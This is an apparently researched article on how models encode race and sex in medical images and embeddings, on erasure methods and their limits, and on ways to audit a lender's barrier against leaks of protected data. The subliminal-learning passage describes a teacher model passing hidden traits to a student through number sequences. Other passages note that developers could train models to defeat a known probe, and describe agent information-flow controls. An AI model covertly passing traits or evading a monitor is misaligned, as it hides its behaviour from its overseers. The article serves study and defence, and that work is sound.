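Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, including those from hospitals whose data the networks had not trained on. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

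The researchers then degraded the images to find out where the signal came from. Reducing an X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. For noise and blur, they altered only the test images, so a network trained on blurred X-rays might have done better. When they filtered out everything except fine texture, the networks still recognised race in images that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays.

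Cropping the X-rays didn't isolate the signal for race either. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Networks given all but one square still separated white patients from others with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91, whichever square was missing. Networks given only one square had AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row.

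Differences in body size and disease explain little of this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together with 0.65. The image networks scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index, and did about as well among patients with no disease finding as among patients in general. In one control, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC to 0.75. Disease may contribute something, although balancing the data may also have left the network with fewer images to learn from. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding such signals in embeddings, likewise detected race and sex among patients with the same diagnosis, but its detection methods agreed only moderately.

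Race is harder to predict from some medical scans than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race poorly. It attributes their limited success with race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues could not find any region, texture or body feature in X-rays that a hospital could mask to hide race while leaving the image useful for diagnosis.

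### Whether diagnostic models use the signal

Networks learn something about race even when their task is to find disease. *Reading Race* froze a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that information about race was available to the original diagnostic layer, but not that the diagnoses depended on it.

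Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for that dependence by training 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They compared how well a probe could predict an attribute from each model with how unequally the model missed disease between groups. The two were positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

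Removing the signal also helped. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial training and another method designed to equalise performance could close this gap with little change in overall AUC. However, the fairer models' predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease less evenly across groups.

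Two later studies found a much weaker link between what a model encodes and how unequal its results are. Both used foundation models, large networks that other developers train once and hospitals can adapt to many tasks. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of 230,697 X-rays, removed the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, and retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

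| Attribute removed | AUC of a probe before removal | Average loss of diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers had relied far more on heart failure than on race, although the embeddings encoded race more strongly. Removing race also barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in disease patterns between groups and to small samples. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the early layers of a network encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps.

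These results conflict with Yang and colleagues' findings less directly than they seem to. Yang and colleagues measured missed disease rather than AUC, and they trained whole networks to detect disease, so the networks could learn to use race in their diagnoses. Kim and colleagues froze the networks and trained only a linear last step. Hospitals commonly fine-tune the whole network, and it is unclear whether race would still matter so little in that case.

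A hospital that uses its own data to remove race or sex from what a model has learned may not get the same benefit at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other institutions. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more, smaller gaps in Boston only weakly predicted smaller gaps elsewhere. One reason is that moving a model to another hospital can change its error rate more for some groups than for others. A model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate in California. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

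Across 42 combinations of outside data set, disease and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute, as measured by a probe, gave smaller fairness gaps than choosing the model that had been fairest in Boston. This is the best evidence here that removing an attribute from a network is worthwhile, even though removal doesn't reliably close any particular gap.

### Adversarial training

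One way to remove an attribute is to train the network against an opponent. An encoder turns each input into a representation, the list of numbers that later layers use. A classifier predicts the target from the representation, while a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute from it. The encoder and classifier learn to minimise

(classifier's error) − λ × (adversary's error),

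where λ sets how much the attribute matters relative to the task. A representation from which the adversary can easily predict race makes this quantity larger, so the encoder learns to avoid it. The adversary meanwhile keeps training to reduce its own error.

A network's representations can still contain an attribute when the adversary trained to predict it does no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training to remove demographic information about writers from representations of their texts, until the adversary could only guess. A new classifier trained on the finished representations still recovered the information substantially better than chance. The same thing happened across several tasks, attributes and data sets.

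The likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary it is trained against, and that adversary must keep adjusting as the encoder changes. A fresh probe is trained on an encoder that no longer changes, for as long as necessary. A lender or hospital that reported its own adversary's score would therefore understate the leak.

Imperfect removal can still be useful. An adversarial method gave the smallest average gaps in Yang and colleagues' tests on outside data. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports fairer results on four diagnostic tasks from a related approach, which trains a network to separate disease features from demographic ones.

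### Linear erasure and its guarantee

Linear erasure offers a proof instead of an opponent, but only against simple models. The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It edits each embedding X into a new embedding X′ that satisfies

Cov(X′, Z) = 0,

where Z is the protected attribute. Zero covariance means that no coordinate of the embedding tends to rise or fall with the attribute. With two groups, this is the same as requiring both groups to have the same average embedding.

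For two groups, the edit is

x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the groups' average embeddings, m is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The fraction measures how far an embedding lies towards one group, and the edit subtracts that amount of d. Among linear edits that achieve zero covariance, this one changes the embeddings least on average. The edit that Karvonen and Marks made to hiring models works in a similar way.

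After the edit, any linear score has the same average in both groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no linear predictor of group membership can then beat a constant guess under any convex loss, a class of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression. A logistic regression can therefore do no better than give everybody the same probability of belonging to a given group.

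A small example shows what this leaves behind. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and two groups of equal size have these values:

| Group | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) or (3, −2), equally often | (2, 2) or (2, −2) |
| B | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Before erasure, a model can tell the group from the first number. The edit sets that number to 2 for everyone, so both groups average (2, 0) and the covariance with group is zero. But the square of the second number is still 4 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Even a small neural network can approximate squaring, so it can still identify every member of both groups.

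The guarantee also doesn't cover every linear rule. A rule that assigns people to group A if their second number exceeds 1, and to group B otherwise, is right 75% of the time, because it correctly identifies half of group A and all of group B. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and counting correct guesses is not one.

An organisation can fit this edit on the analytics side, where it holds the attribute, and then apply it to new embeddings without knowing anyone's group. *LEACE* also describes an "oracle" version that changes the embeddings even less but needs each person's recorded attribute. The oracle version fails the noninterference standard, because changing the recorded attribute would change the embedding that crosses to the decision side.

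### What nonlinear probes recover

Recent tests show that real embeddings resemble the small example. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from chest X-ray embeddings, then trained new probes. The table gives the AUCs for RAD-DINO, a foundation model for radiology.

| Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
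|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

The nonlinear probe, a network with one hidden layer, predicted sex almost as well as it would have without the erasure. Race and age became harder to recover but could still be detected. The linear probe also still detected sex to some extent, perhaps because the researchers fitted the edit to individual X-rays but trained the probe on each patient's average.

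He and colleagues found much the same in photographs of faces. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four foundation models. On new images, linear probes for the erased attribute scored 0.54 to 0.55, while nonlinear probes scored 0.86 to 0.90. After Kim and colleagues' linear removal, a nonlinear probe still recovered race with an AUC of 0.91 and sex with an AUC of 0.97.

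Erasure did change some diagnoses. In Askari and Golnari's data, models wrongly labeled sick patients healthy more often among those under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4 with one foundation model, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The gap between Black and white patients narrowed from 9.5 points to 4.4 with the first model, though this could be due to chance, and barely changed with RAD-DINO. The diagnostic models were themselves nonlinear, so they could still have used any demographic information that erasure left behind. Erasure lowered their diagnostic AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

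### Why full independence costs accuracy

A stronger method might also remove the nonlinear traces and make the representation fully independent of the attribute. But if the attribute is correlated with the target, full independence limits how accurately the representation can predict the target, whatever technique is used.

Suppose a disease affects 60% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size. Any diagnosis computed from a representation that is fully independent of group must flag the same share of both groups. If it flags 45% of each, it misses at least 15 sick people per 100 in the first group, a quarter of those with the disease, and wrongly flags at least 15 healthy people per 100 in the second. At least 15% of all diagnoses are then wrong, even if the original X-rays showed the disease perfectly. Any other shared rate between 30% and 60% gives the same minimum, and rates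 outside that range give a higher one. In general, the minimum error for two equal groups is half the difference between their disease rates.

The errors also fall unequally. In this example, sick patients in the first group have at least a 25% chance of a missed diagnosis, while the model could detect every sick patient in the second. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the attribute and target are correlated, a score that carries any information about the target can't be independent of the attribute both overall and among people with the same target value.

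Linear erasure has a milder version of this drawback, mainly in linear models. He and colleagues demonstrated this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The target to predict was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

| Measured on RAD-DINO embeddings | Original | After LEACE |
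|---|---|---|
| Linear model detecting a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Nonlinear model detecting a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Best attack on the tube, linear or nonlinear | 0.934 | 0.804 |

A hospital with a linear diagnostic model would bear most of the loss, while someone with a nonlinear probe could still detect the tube fairly well. The loss was much smaller where the attribute and target were only weakly related. Across the pairs of facial attributes, linear models lost less than 0.02 of AUC on average. He and colleagues also derive a formula that an organisation can use to estimate the largest part of the loss before it erases anything.

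They propose an alternative that erases only what reveals the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. With this method, the linear model's AUC recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE. The method corresponds to conditional independence. It works only if the recorded target is fair, and a lender's past approvals may not be.

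Another method made the leak worse. It subtracts from each embedding the average difference associated with the patient's recorded attribute, here whether they had a tube, much as the oracle version of LEACE does. Most of that difference came from the diagnosis rather than the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting it therefore pushed those with and without a tube apart. This raised a nonlinear probe's AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 over the original embeddings.

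### Traits passed on through training data

Erasure acts on the embeddings that one model passes to another, but a model can also influence another by generating its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one surprising form of this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example.
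2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982.
3. The researchers keep only data that contain no explicit mention of the trait.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers.

The student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and even making cat puns. Cloud and colleagues observed this when teacher and student shared a base model, the trained network from which both had started. They found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a smaller open one, and another team found it in a version of Google's Gemma. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

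The traits in these experiments were preferences and behaviours of the teacher, not attributes of applicants or patients, so the results don't show that a person's race can pass through a column of unrelated numbers. The résumés in Leininger and colleagues' study are more direct evidence that generated text can carry a personal attribute, because the choice between near-synonyms revealed the applicant's sex.

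Subliminal learning suggests a risk when a lender trains its decision model on material generated by a model from the analytics side. If the analytics model had learned from data on race to favour one group, the decision model might acquire that tendency even if a reviewer had deleted every reference to race from that material. Starting the two models from different base models might reduce the risk, but Cloud and colleagues' experiments did not involve lending decisions.

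## How a barrier could be audited

An audit of the lender's barrier needs several tests because no single test covers all four leak routes. The table lists six, in the order an auditor might run them.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Map data, logins and staff | Direct access, people on both sides, downstream features of unknown origin | Proxies and private conversations |
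| Put random values in the race field | A race field that reaches the decision directly or through a downstream feature | Proxies, and general knowledge that people carry across |
| Run an attribute probe at every interface | Proxies and downstream features that reveal race | Whether the decision uses them, and signals too subtle for the probe |
| Change proxies in paired files | A decision that depends on a particular proxy | Proxies that nobody thought to change |
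| Compare groups with equal legitimate factors | Unequal decisions from any route | Which route caused them |
| Look for behaviour that only a leak explains | Direct access and tips from people | Proxies, and leaks too rare to show in the statistics |

### Mapping data, logins and staff

The auditor starts at the lender's race table and follows the data forward, noting which jobs copy it, which tables and reports those jobs fill, and which people and programs can open each one. The auditor then works backward from the decision, tracing every model input and every item on the underwriter's screen to its source. If nobody can say how the fairness team's "risk adjustment" was computed, that is itself an audit finding.

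Each login should belong to one person, unlike the shared logins the SEC alleged at Virtu. The map also covers staff who have changed sides and staff above the wall. It records what they learned, what they did next, and the dates of both. If the head of risk read a report on approval rates by race on March 3 and moved the cut-off on March 10, an auditor should be able to see both dates.

A map shows where information could flow but not whether it did. It also doesn't flag a postcode, which can act as a proxy for a protected attribute, because the decision side has permission to use it.

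### Labels that follow data through an AI agent

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so data may take a different path on every run. Information-flow labels record that path as the agent runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that uses such labels.

Each piece of data carries a label, such as a list of the people who may read it. Anything made from two pieces gets only the names that appear on both lists. Suppose the fairness analyst and the head of risk may read the race table, while the head of risk and the underwriter may read loan applications. An agent without any special safeguards might then do the following:

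1. It reads an application, so its working context carries the label "head of risk, underwriter".
2. It looks up the applicant in the race table, and the label shrinks to "head of risk".
3. It tries to send a note to the underwriter.
4. Before the message goes out, a policy check finds that the underwriter is not on the label and blocks it.

The check works regardless of the note's contents. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a language model's output, so the system treats every input as having influenced it.

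*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this caution can quickly make an agent's label too restrictive. In the example, reading the race table once would stop the agent from telling the underwriter anything. Fides reduces the problem by storing restricted results in variables, which the agent can pass on without reading. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about a variable. A policy may then release the answer if the answer can carry very little information, such as a yes or no.

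That exception makes sense against the threat Costa and colleagues had in mind, an attacker who hides instructions in an email or steals documents. It would be unsafe for a protected attribute, because a single yes or no can reveal the whole attribute when there are only two groups.

These labels also miss what an agent reveals through its choices. If an agent reads the race table and sends some applications to a fast queue and others to a slow one, anyone who can see the queues may learn something about race. Costa and colleagues show that their method can stop direct flows of data but not these indirect ones. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use any tool with visible effects.

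Labels also need to outlast a conversation, or one agent could save a note about an applicant's maternity leave and another could read it weeks later without any restriction. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) stores the labels with the files. It monitors which files and network sources a command reads, combines their labels, and attaches the result to every file the command changes. An agent that opens one of these files in a later session inherits its restrictions.

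On everyday office tasks, Flowsh required human approval 5.8 times less often per completed task than a permissive sandbox (a restricted area for running commands), but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. People tend to stop reading approval requests, so fewer requests may make each approval more meaningful. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission prompts.

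*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labelling everything an agent writes to memory, retrieves or receives from a tool. Sensitive information could move to a less trusted destination only through an auditable release. At a lender, the record of these releases would show an auditor what the fairness team had deliberately sent across the barrier. But labels don't keep out proxies, because a postcode would carry a label that lets the underwriter read it.

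### Random values in the race field

To test whether the race field affects decisions, the auditor prepares realistic loan files, assigns each a race at random and enters it where the lender stores the real values. The auditor then clears any stored scores or summaries and runs the files through the whole pipeline. Random assignment gives the groups the same mix of incomes and postcodes, apart from chance differences, so a gap in approval rates too large to be chance must come from the recorded race.

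With n files per group and an approval rate of p, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The table shows the margin for an approval rate of 50%. The last column gives the smallest true difference that the test would detect at least four times in five.

| Files per group | 95% margin | Difference it would usually catch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
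| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

An auditor who finds no difference with 500 files per group therefore can't rule out an effect of 5 percentage points.

If the pipeline always gives the same answer to the same file, the auditor can test it more precisely by running each file twice and changing only the recorded race. Any change in the decision violates noninterference. If no decision changes across 500 randomly chosen files, the auditor can be 95% confident that recorded race affects the decision in fewer than about 0.6% of such files. With 10,000 files, the limit is 0.03%. Random assignment is still necessary for underwriters, who might recognise a file they had seen before, and it is simpler for language models whose answers vary from run to run.

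The test misses proxies because a random value has no connection with anyone's postcode. It also misses any influence race had while the lender was building the model. To check for that, the auditor could shuffle the race column among past applicants, rebuild the model, and see whether it differs from one built with the true column. But nobody can rerun staff decisions this way. If the head of risk moved the cut-off after reading a report on race, the new cut-off applies equally to every test file, so the test would miss race's influence on it.

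### Probes at every interface

The auditor next trains an attribute probe on whatever crosses each interface, such as the scoring model's inputs or the file that reaches the underwriter. A loan file will nearly always reveal something about race, so it helps to measure how much each item adds. Suppose the probe predicts race with an AUC of 0.80 from the ordinary inputs, and 0.88 when the fairness team's "risk adjustment" is added. The adjustment then carries information about race that the probe could not extract from the other inputs.

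If no better probe exists, the AUC also limits the gap in approval rates between two groups to at most 2 × AUC − 1, under any rule that uses only the same inputs. An AUC of 0.55 allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. An AUC of 0.70 allows up to 40 points, which is exactly the gap produced by approving people based on a single feature that 70% of one group and 30% of the other have.

An auditor whose probe finds nothing can rarely show that a better probe would also find nothing. The probe may be too simple, like the linear probes that missed most of the information about sex in X-ray embeddings. It may also have too little data. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin around an AUC of 0.5 is about 0.036, so a true value of 0.53 could easily go unnoticed. Information can also cross through several interfaces in pieces that reveal nothing separately, which is a reason to train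 another probe on all the interfaces together.

Developers shouldn't have access to the auditor's probe in advance, because they could train the model to defeat only that probe, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

An auditor can make a negative result more convincing by planting a signal that the probe should find. The planted signal would serve the same purpose as the regular clients in the currency-dealer study. It could be an artificial feature present in 55% of one group and 45% of the other. A probe that misses this feature would probably miss a real leak of the same size. Finding it is only partly reassuring, because a real signal could be harder to recognise.

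### Changing proxies in paired files

To test whether a proxy affects decisions, the auditor makes two versions of a file that differ only in that proxy. For example, one version has a postcode from a mostly white area and the other has a postcode from a mostly Black area.

Suppose the lender processes 500 such pairs. In 40 it refuses only the version with the Black area's postcode, and in 20 it refuses only the other version. The refusal rate is therefore 4 percentage points higher with the Black area's postcode, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. That margin is about half what 500 separate files per group would give, because each file serves as its own comparison.

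Changing one item can produce an implausible file. If the postcode changes but the house price and school district still match the old area, the mismatch may affect the model's output. Changing all three together avoids this but doesn't show which one affected the output. The output may also change for a legitimate reason, since postcode is related to local house prices. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing areas with similar house prices but different racial make-up.

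Paired files can't reveal a proxy that nobody thought to change. The probe can help find such proxies, because the inputs it relies on most are good candidates for testing.

### Comparing groups

An auditor can compare real decisions between racial groups among applicants who are alike in legitimate factors. This can reveal the combined effect of every route from race to the decision, including proxies the auditor never identified. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes a case where changing a person's recorded race could not change the outcome, but a gap between racial groups still exists.

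Researchers linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, which include self-reported race, to car insurance premiums. Each voter's premium was the average quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code, with a fixed car, credit rating and driving record. Race could therefore be related to the premium only through zip code, age and sex. Premiums still averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters.

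The gap was $2.55 after the researchers controlled for age and sex, and $1.74 after they also controlled for income, poverty and unemployment in the zip code. A regression can't show whether a poor neighbourhood is a legitimate reason for a higher premium. An auditor may find no gap after controlling for every proxy, or mistake real differences in risk for discrimination after controlling for nothing. The auditor should therefore decide which factors are legitimate before seeing the results.

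### Looking for behaviour that only a leak explains

A gap between groups doesn't show whether the race field leaked or the model used proxies. Banks pose a similar problem, because a profitable trade could reflect inside information or skill. Tuch (2014) argued in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* that banks' information barriers fail partly because misuse is hard to detect and prove. Tuch proposed that regulators detect and prove it with statistical evidence that rules out skill and coincidence as explanations for abnormal trading returns. Haselmann and colleagues tested German banks using much the same logic.

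A lender's auditor could apply this idea to applicants whose group the probe would guess wrong from their files. Suppose the probe gives each applicant in a set a 20% chance of being Black, based on everything in their files. If that probability is accurate, the Black and white applicants in the set have the same mix of files, because any kind of file more common in one group would have a different probability. A decision based only on the files should therefore approve both groups at about the same rate.

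If the lender approves 50% of the white applicants in the set but 40% of the Black applicants, the decision side probably has information about race that isn't in the files. With 1,600 white and 400 Black applicants, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 10-point gap.

The extra information might have come from the race table or from an underwriter who had met the applicants. The probe's probabilities could also be wrong. Timing can help separate these explanations. A leak would be more likely if the gap appeared the day after a new job began copying data between systems.

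The lender could also store a random tag beside each applicant's race. Because the tag is random, it has no proxies, so if decisions depend on it, data from the table must be reaching the decision side. This test would catch a model that received every column, but not an employee who looked up only race.

### Checking for race without a table of race

An auditor can map the system, assign random values and change proxies without knowing any real applicant's race. The other three tests need real or estimated race, and holding that data creates the risk the barrier is supposed to control.

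Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether booking requests from different groups succeed at different rates. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third party estimates demographics and an external facilitator helps with the computation. The project also protects individuals with k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. Under k-anonymity, each record matches at least k − 1 others in the details that could identify a person. But if five matching records all belong to Black guests, anyone who knows that a guest is among the five also knows the guest's race. P-sensitivity prevents this by requiring at least p different values of the sensitive attribute in each set of matching records.

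LinkedIn, where Osoba and colleagues work, keeps the measurement inside the company but splits it between two teams. Only about 6% of its members in the United States have reported their race or ethnicity, and those who did may not be typical. The company therefore combines their answers with BISG estimates for everyone else. Its system works roughly as follows:

1. The responsible-AI team prepares each member's estimated probabilities of belonging to each racial group. It randomly changes some of the self-reported answers first, so that no later result can reveal with certainty what a member said.
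2. The product team holds the members' scores and outcomes. Both teams encrypt their member lists with a method that gives the same result whichever team's key comes first, so they can match members without showing each other the lists.
3. The product team encrypts the outcomes and sends them to the responsible-AI team, which multiplies them by the probabilities and adds them up without decrypting them.
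4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the individual data and keys.

The system can compare how often a search shows Black members and everyone else without assigning a race to any member. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and a recruiter's search shows the first and third but not the second. The probabilities for the two members shown add up to 0.9, and those for all three add up to 1.4, so the estimated rate for Black members is 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%. For everyone else, the same calculation uses the probabilities of not being Black (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9) and gives 1.1 / 1.6, or 69%.

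LinkedIn rejected designs that would have kept a lasting table of race estimates, even an encrypted one. Its earlier report, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), explains that neither team should learn a member's identity, estimated race and test data together. Even with encryption, someone could learn about a member from the final totals by running the measurement on 1,000 members, repeating it without that member, and subtracting. LinkedIn therefore also requires legal approval and a minimum group size.

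This design suits comparisons between groups, which mostly require sums. It is much less suited to training a neural network as a probe. Outsiders also have to trust LinkedIn, because it controls both teams.

Kilbertus and co-authors' *Blind Justice* (2018) proposed splitting people's encrypted attributes between the company and a regulator, so that neither could read them alone. Together, the two could check whether a model met a fairness rule, train one that did, or verify that a particular decision came from the approved model. The method would use attributes people reported themselves rather than estimates, so it would work only if enough people were willing to report them.

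Using a trusted third party that holds data on both race and decisions is simpler, and that party could run any of the tests, including a neural probe. Xin and colleagues point to United Kingdom government work on such data intermediaries, which would let an insurer test its prices without seeing anyone's race. But another organisation would then hold a sensitive table that could leak.

### How estimated race hides and invents gaps

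Estimating race avoids collecting it, but the estimates can make a gap look too small or too large. Wang and colleagues make this point about weak proxies in general, and the North Carolina data show how it happens. Xin and colleagues used voters' reported race, but also estimated race with a version of BISG that includes first names, and assigned each person to the most likely group.

Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% had reported being white. It also labelled almost a third of all Black voters as white. Each estimated group is therefore a mixture, and its average premium is a weighted average:

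estimated group's average = sum over true groups of (share of the estimated group × true group's average).

If white voters' average premium is set at zero, the true Black average is $2.66. Mixing lowers the average for people labelled Black to $2.08, because many of them are white, and raises the average for people labelled white to $0.37, because some of them belong to groups with higher premiums. The apparent gap is then $1.71, so mixing alone would hide more than a third of the real difference.

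However, when the researchers compared actual premiums between the estimated groups, the gap was $3.42, which is $0.76 more than the real one. The mixing calculation assumes that Black voters whom the method labels white pay the same on average as other Black voters. But the method is more likely to label a Black voter correctly in a mostly Black area, and premiums also vary by area. The gap between the estimated groups therefore partly reflects differences between neighbourhoods rather than races.

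Controlling for age, sex and neighbourhood conditions didn't remove the problem. The table shows the gaps relative to white voters, in dollars a month.

| Group | Reported race, no controls | Estimated race, no controls | Reported race, with controls | Estimated race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

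With the controls in place, the estimates were very accurate for Asian voters but overstated the gap for Black voters by 31%. An auditor with only estimates of race couldn't have known which result to trust. Using probabilities instead of labels, as LinkedIn does, avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but errors related to the outcome can still bias the result. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as diagnostic tools rather than definitive measures of discrimination.

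### Bounds from separate data sets

An auditor can also calculate the range of gaps between groups that the available data allow, instead of estimating anyone's race. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while census data show how ethnicity and occupation are related. Their method searches for every combined distribution that fits both sources and calculates the approval gap for each.

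Suppose a bank approves everyone with high savings, which includes 60% of professionals and 20% of manual workers. Of two equally sized ethnic groups, group A is 70% professionals and 30% manual workers, and group B is the reverse.

| Assumption about savings within each occupation | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are unrelated to ethnicity | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
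| Group A has as many of the high savers as possible | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| Group B has as many of the high savers as possible | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

All three cases fit the data, so the bank can say only that the gap is between −20 and 80 points, unless it assumes something about savings. Better data would narrow this range, particularly if the two sources shared more variables.

In 25,000 simulated cases, the calculated range always contained the true gap. An audit report would probably give a single number, though, and the average of all the possible gaps was much less reliable. It was nearly correct on average, but its errors had a spread of about 15 percentage points. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and computation grows exponentially as variables are added, so the method isn't yet practical for a loan file with dozens of inputs.

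### What European law allows

European Union law now lets many more organisations use sensitive data to test for bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

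The article concerns "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. An organisation may process them only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
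- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with records of that access.
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity requirement, and the final text keeps it. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a doesn't itself oblige these organisations to test for bias.

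The conditions favour an audit that starts with tests using random values and paired files, since those tests can use invented applicants. The conditions also effectively require an information barrier, because the organisation has to control and record access to the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes independent audits harder. It seems to rule out sending a table of applicants' race to a trusted third party. It is less clear whether an outside auditor who works on the lender's own systems counts as another party, or whether sending encrypted values counts as transmitting the data. LinkedIn's approach of keeping both teams inside one company would probably comply with the ban more easily.

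The deletion rule also complicates repeat audits. A lender that corrects a bias and deletes the race data can't later use the same data to check whether the bias has returned in a retrained model. It would have to collect the data again and show again that it was necessary.

The permission already applies, but most duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring start on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original date was August 2, 2026.

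### Who should audit, and when

The lender's staff can map the system and run random-value tests, because this work must be repeated often and needs no real data on race. An outside auditor should choose the probes and legitimate factors, and should sample the original records instead of starting from the company's totals, as Guidehouse did with Meta. Ramineni and colleagues note that New York City already requires independent bias audits for AI used in employment decisions. Supervisors also have a role, especially where different authorities hold the relevant records, as in Germany.

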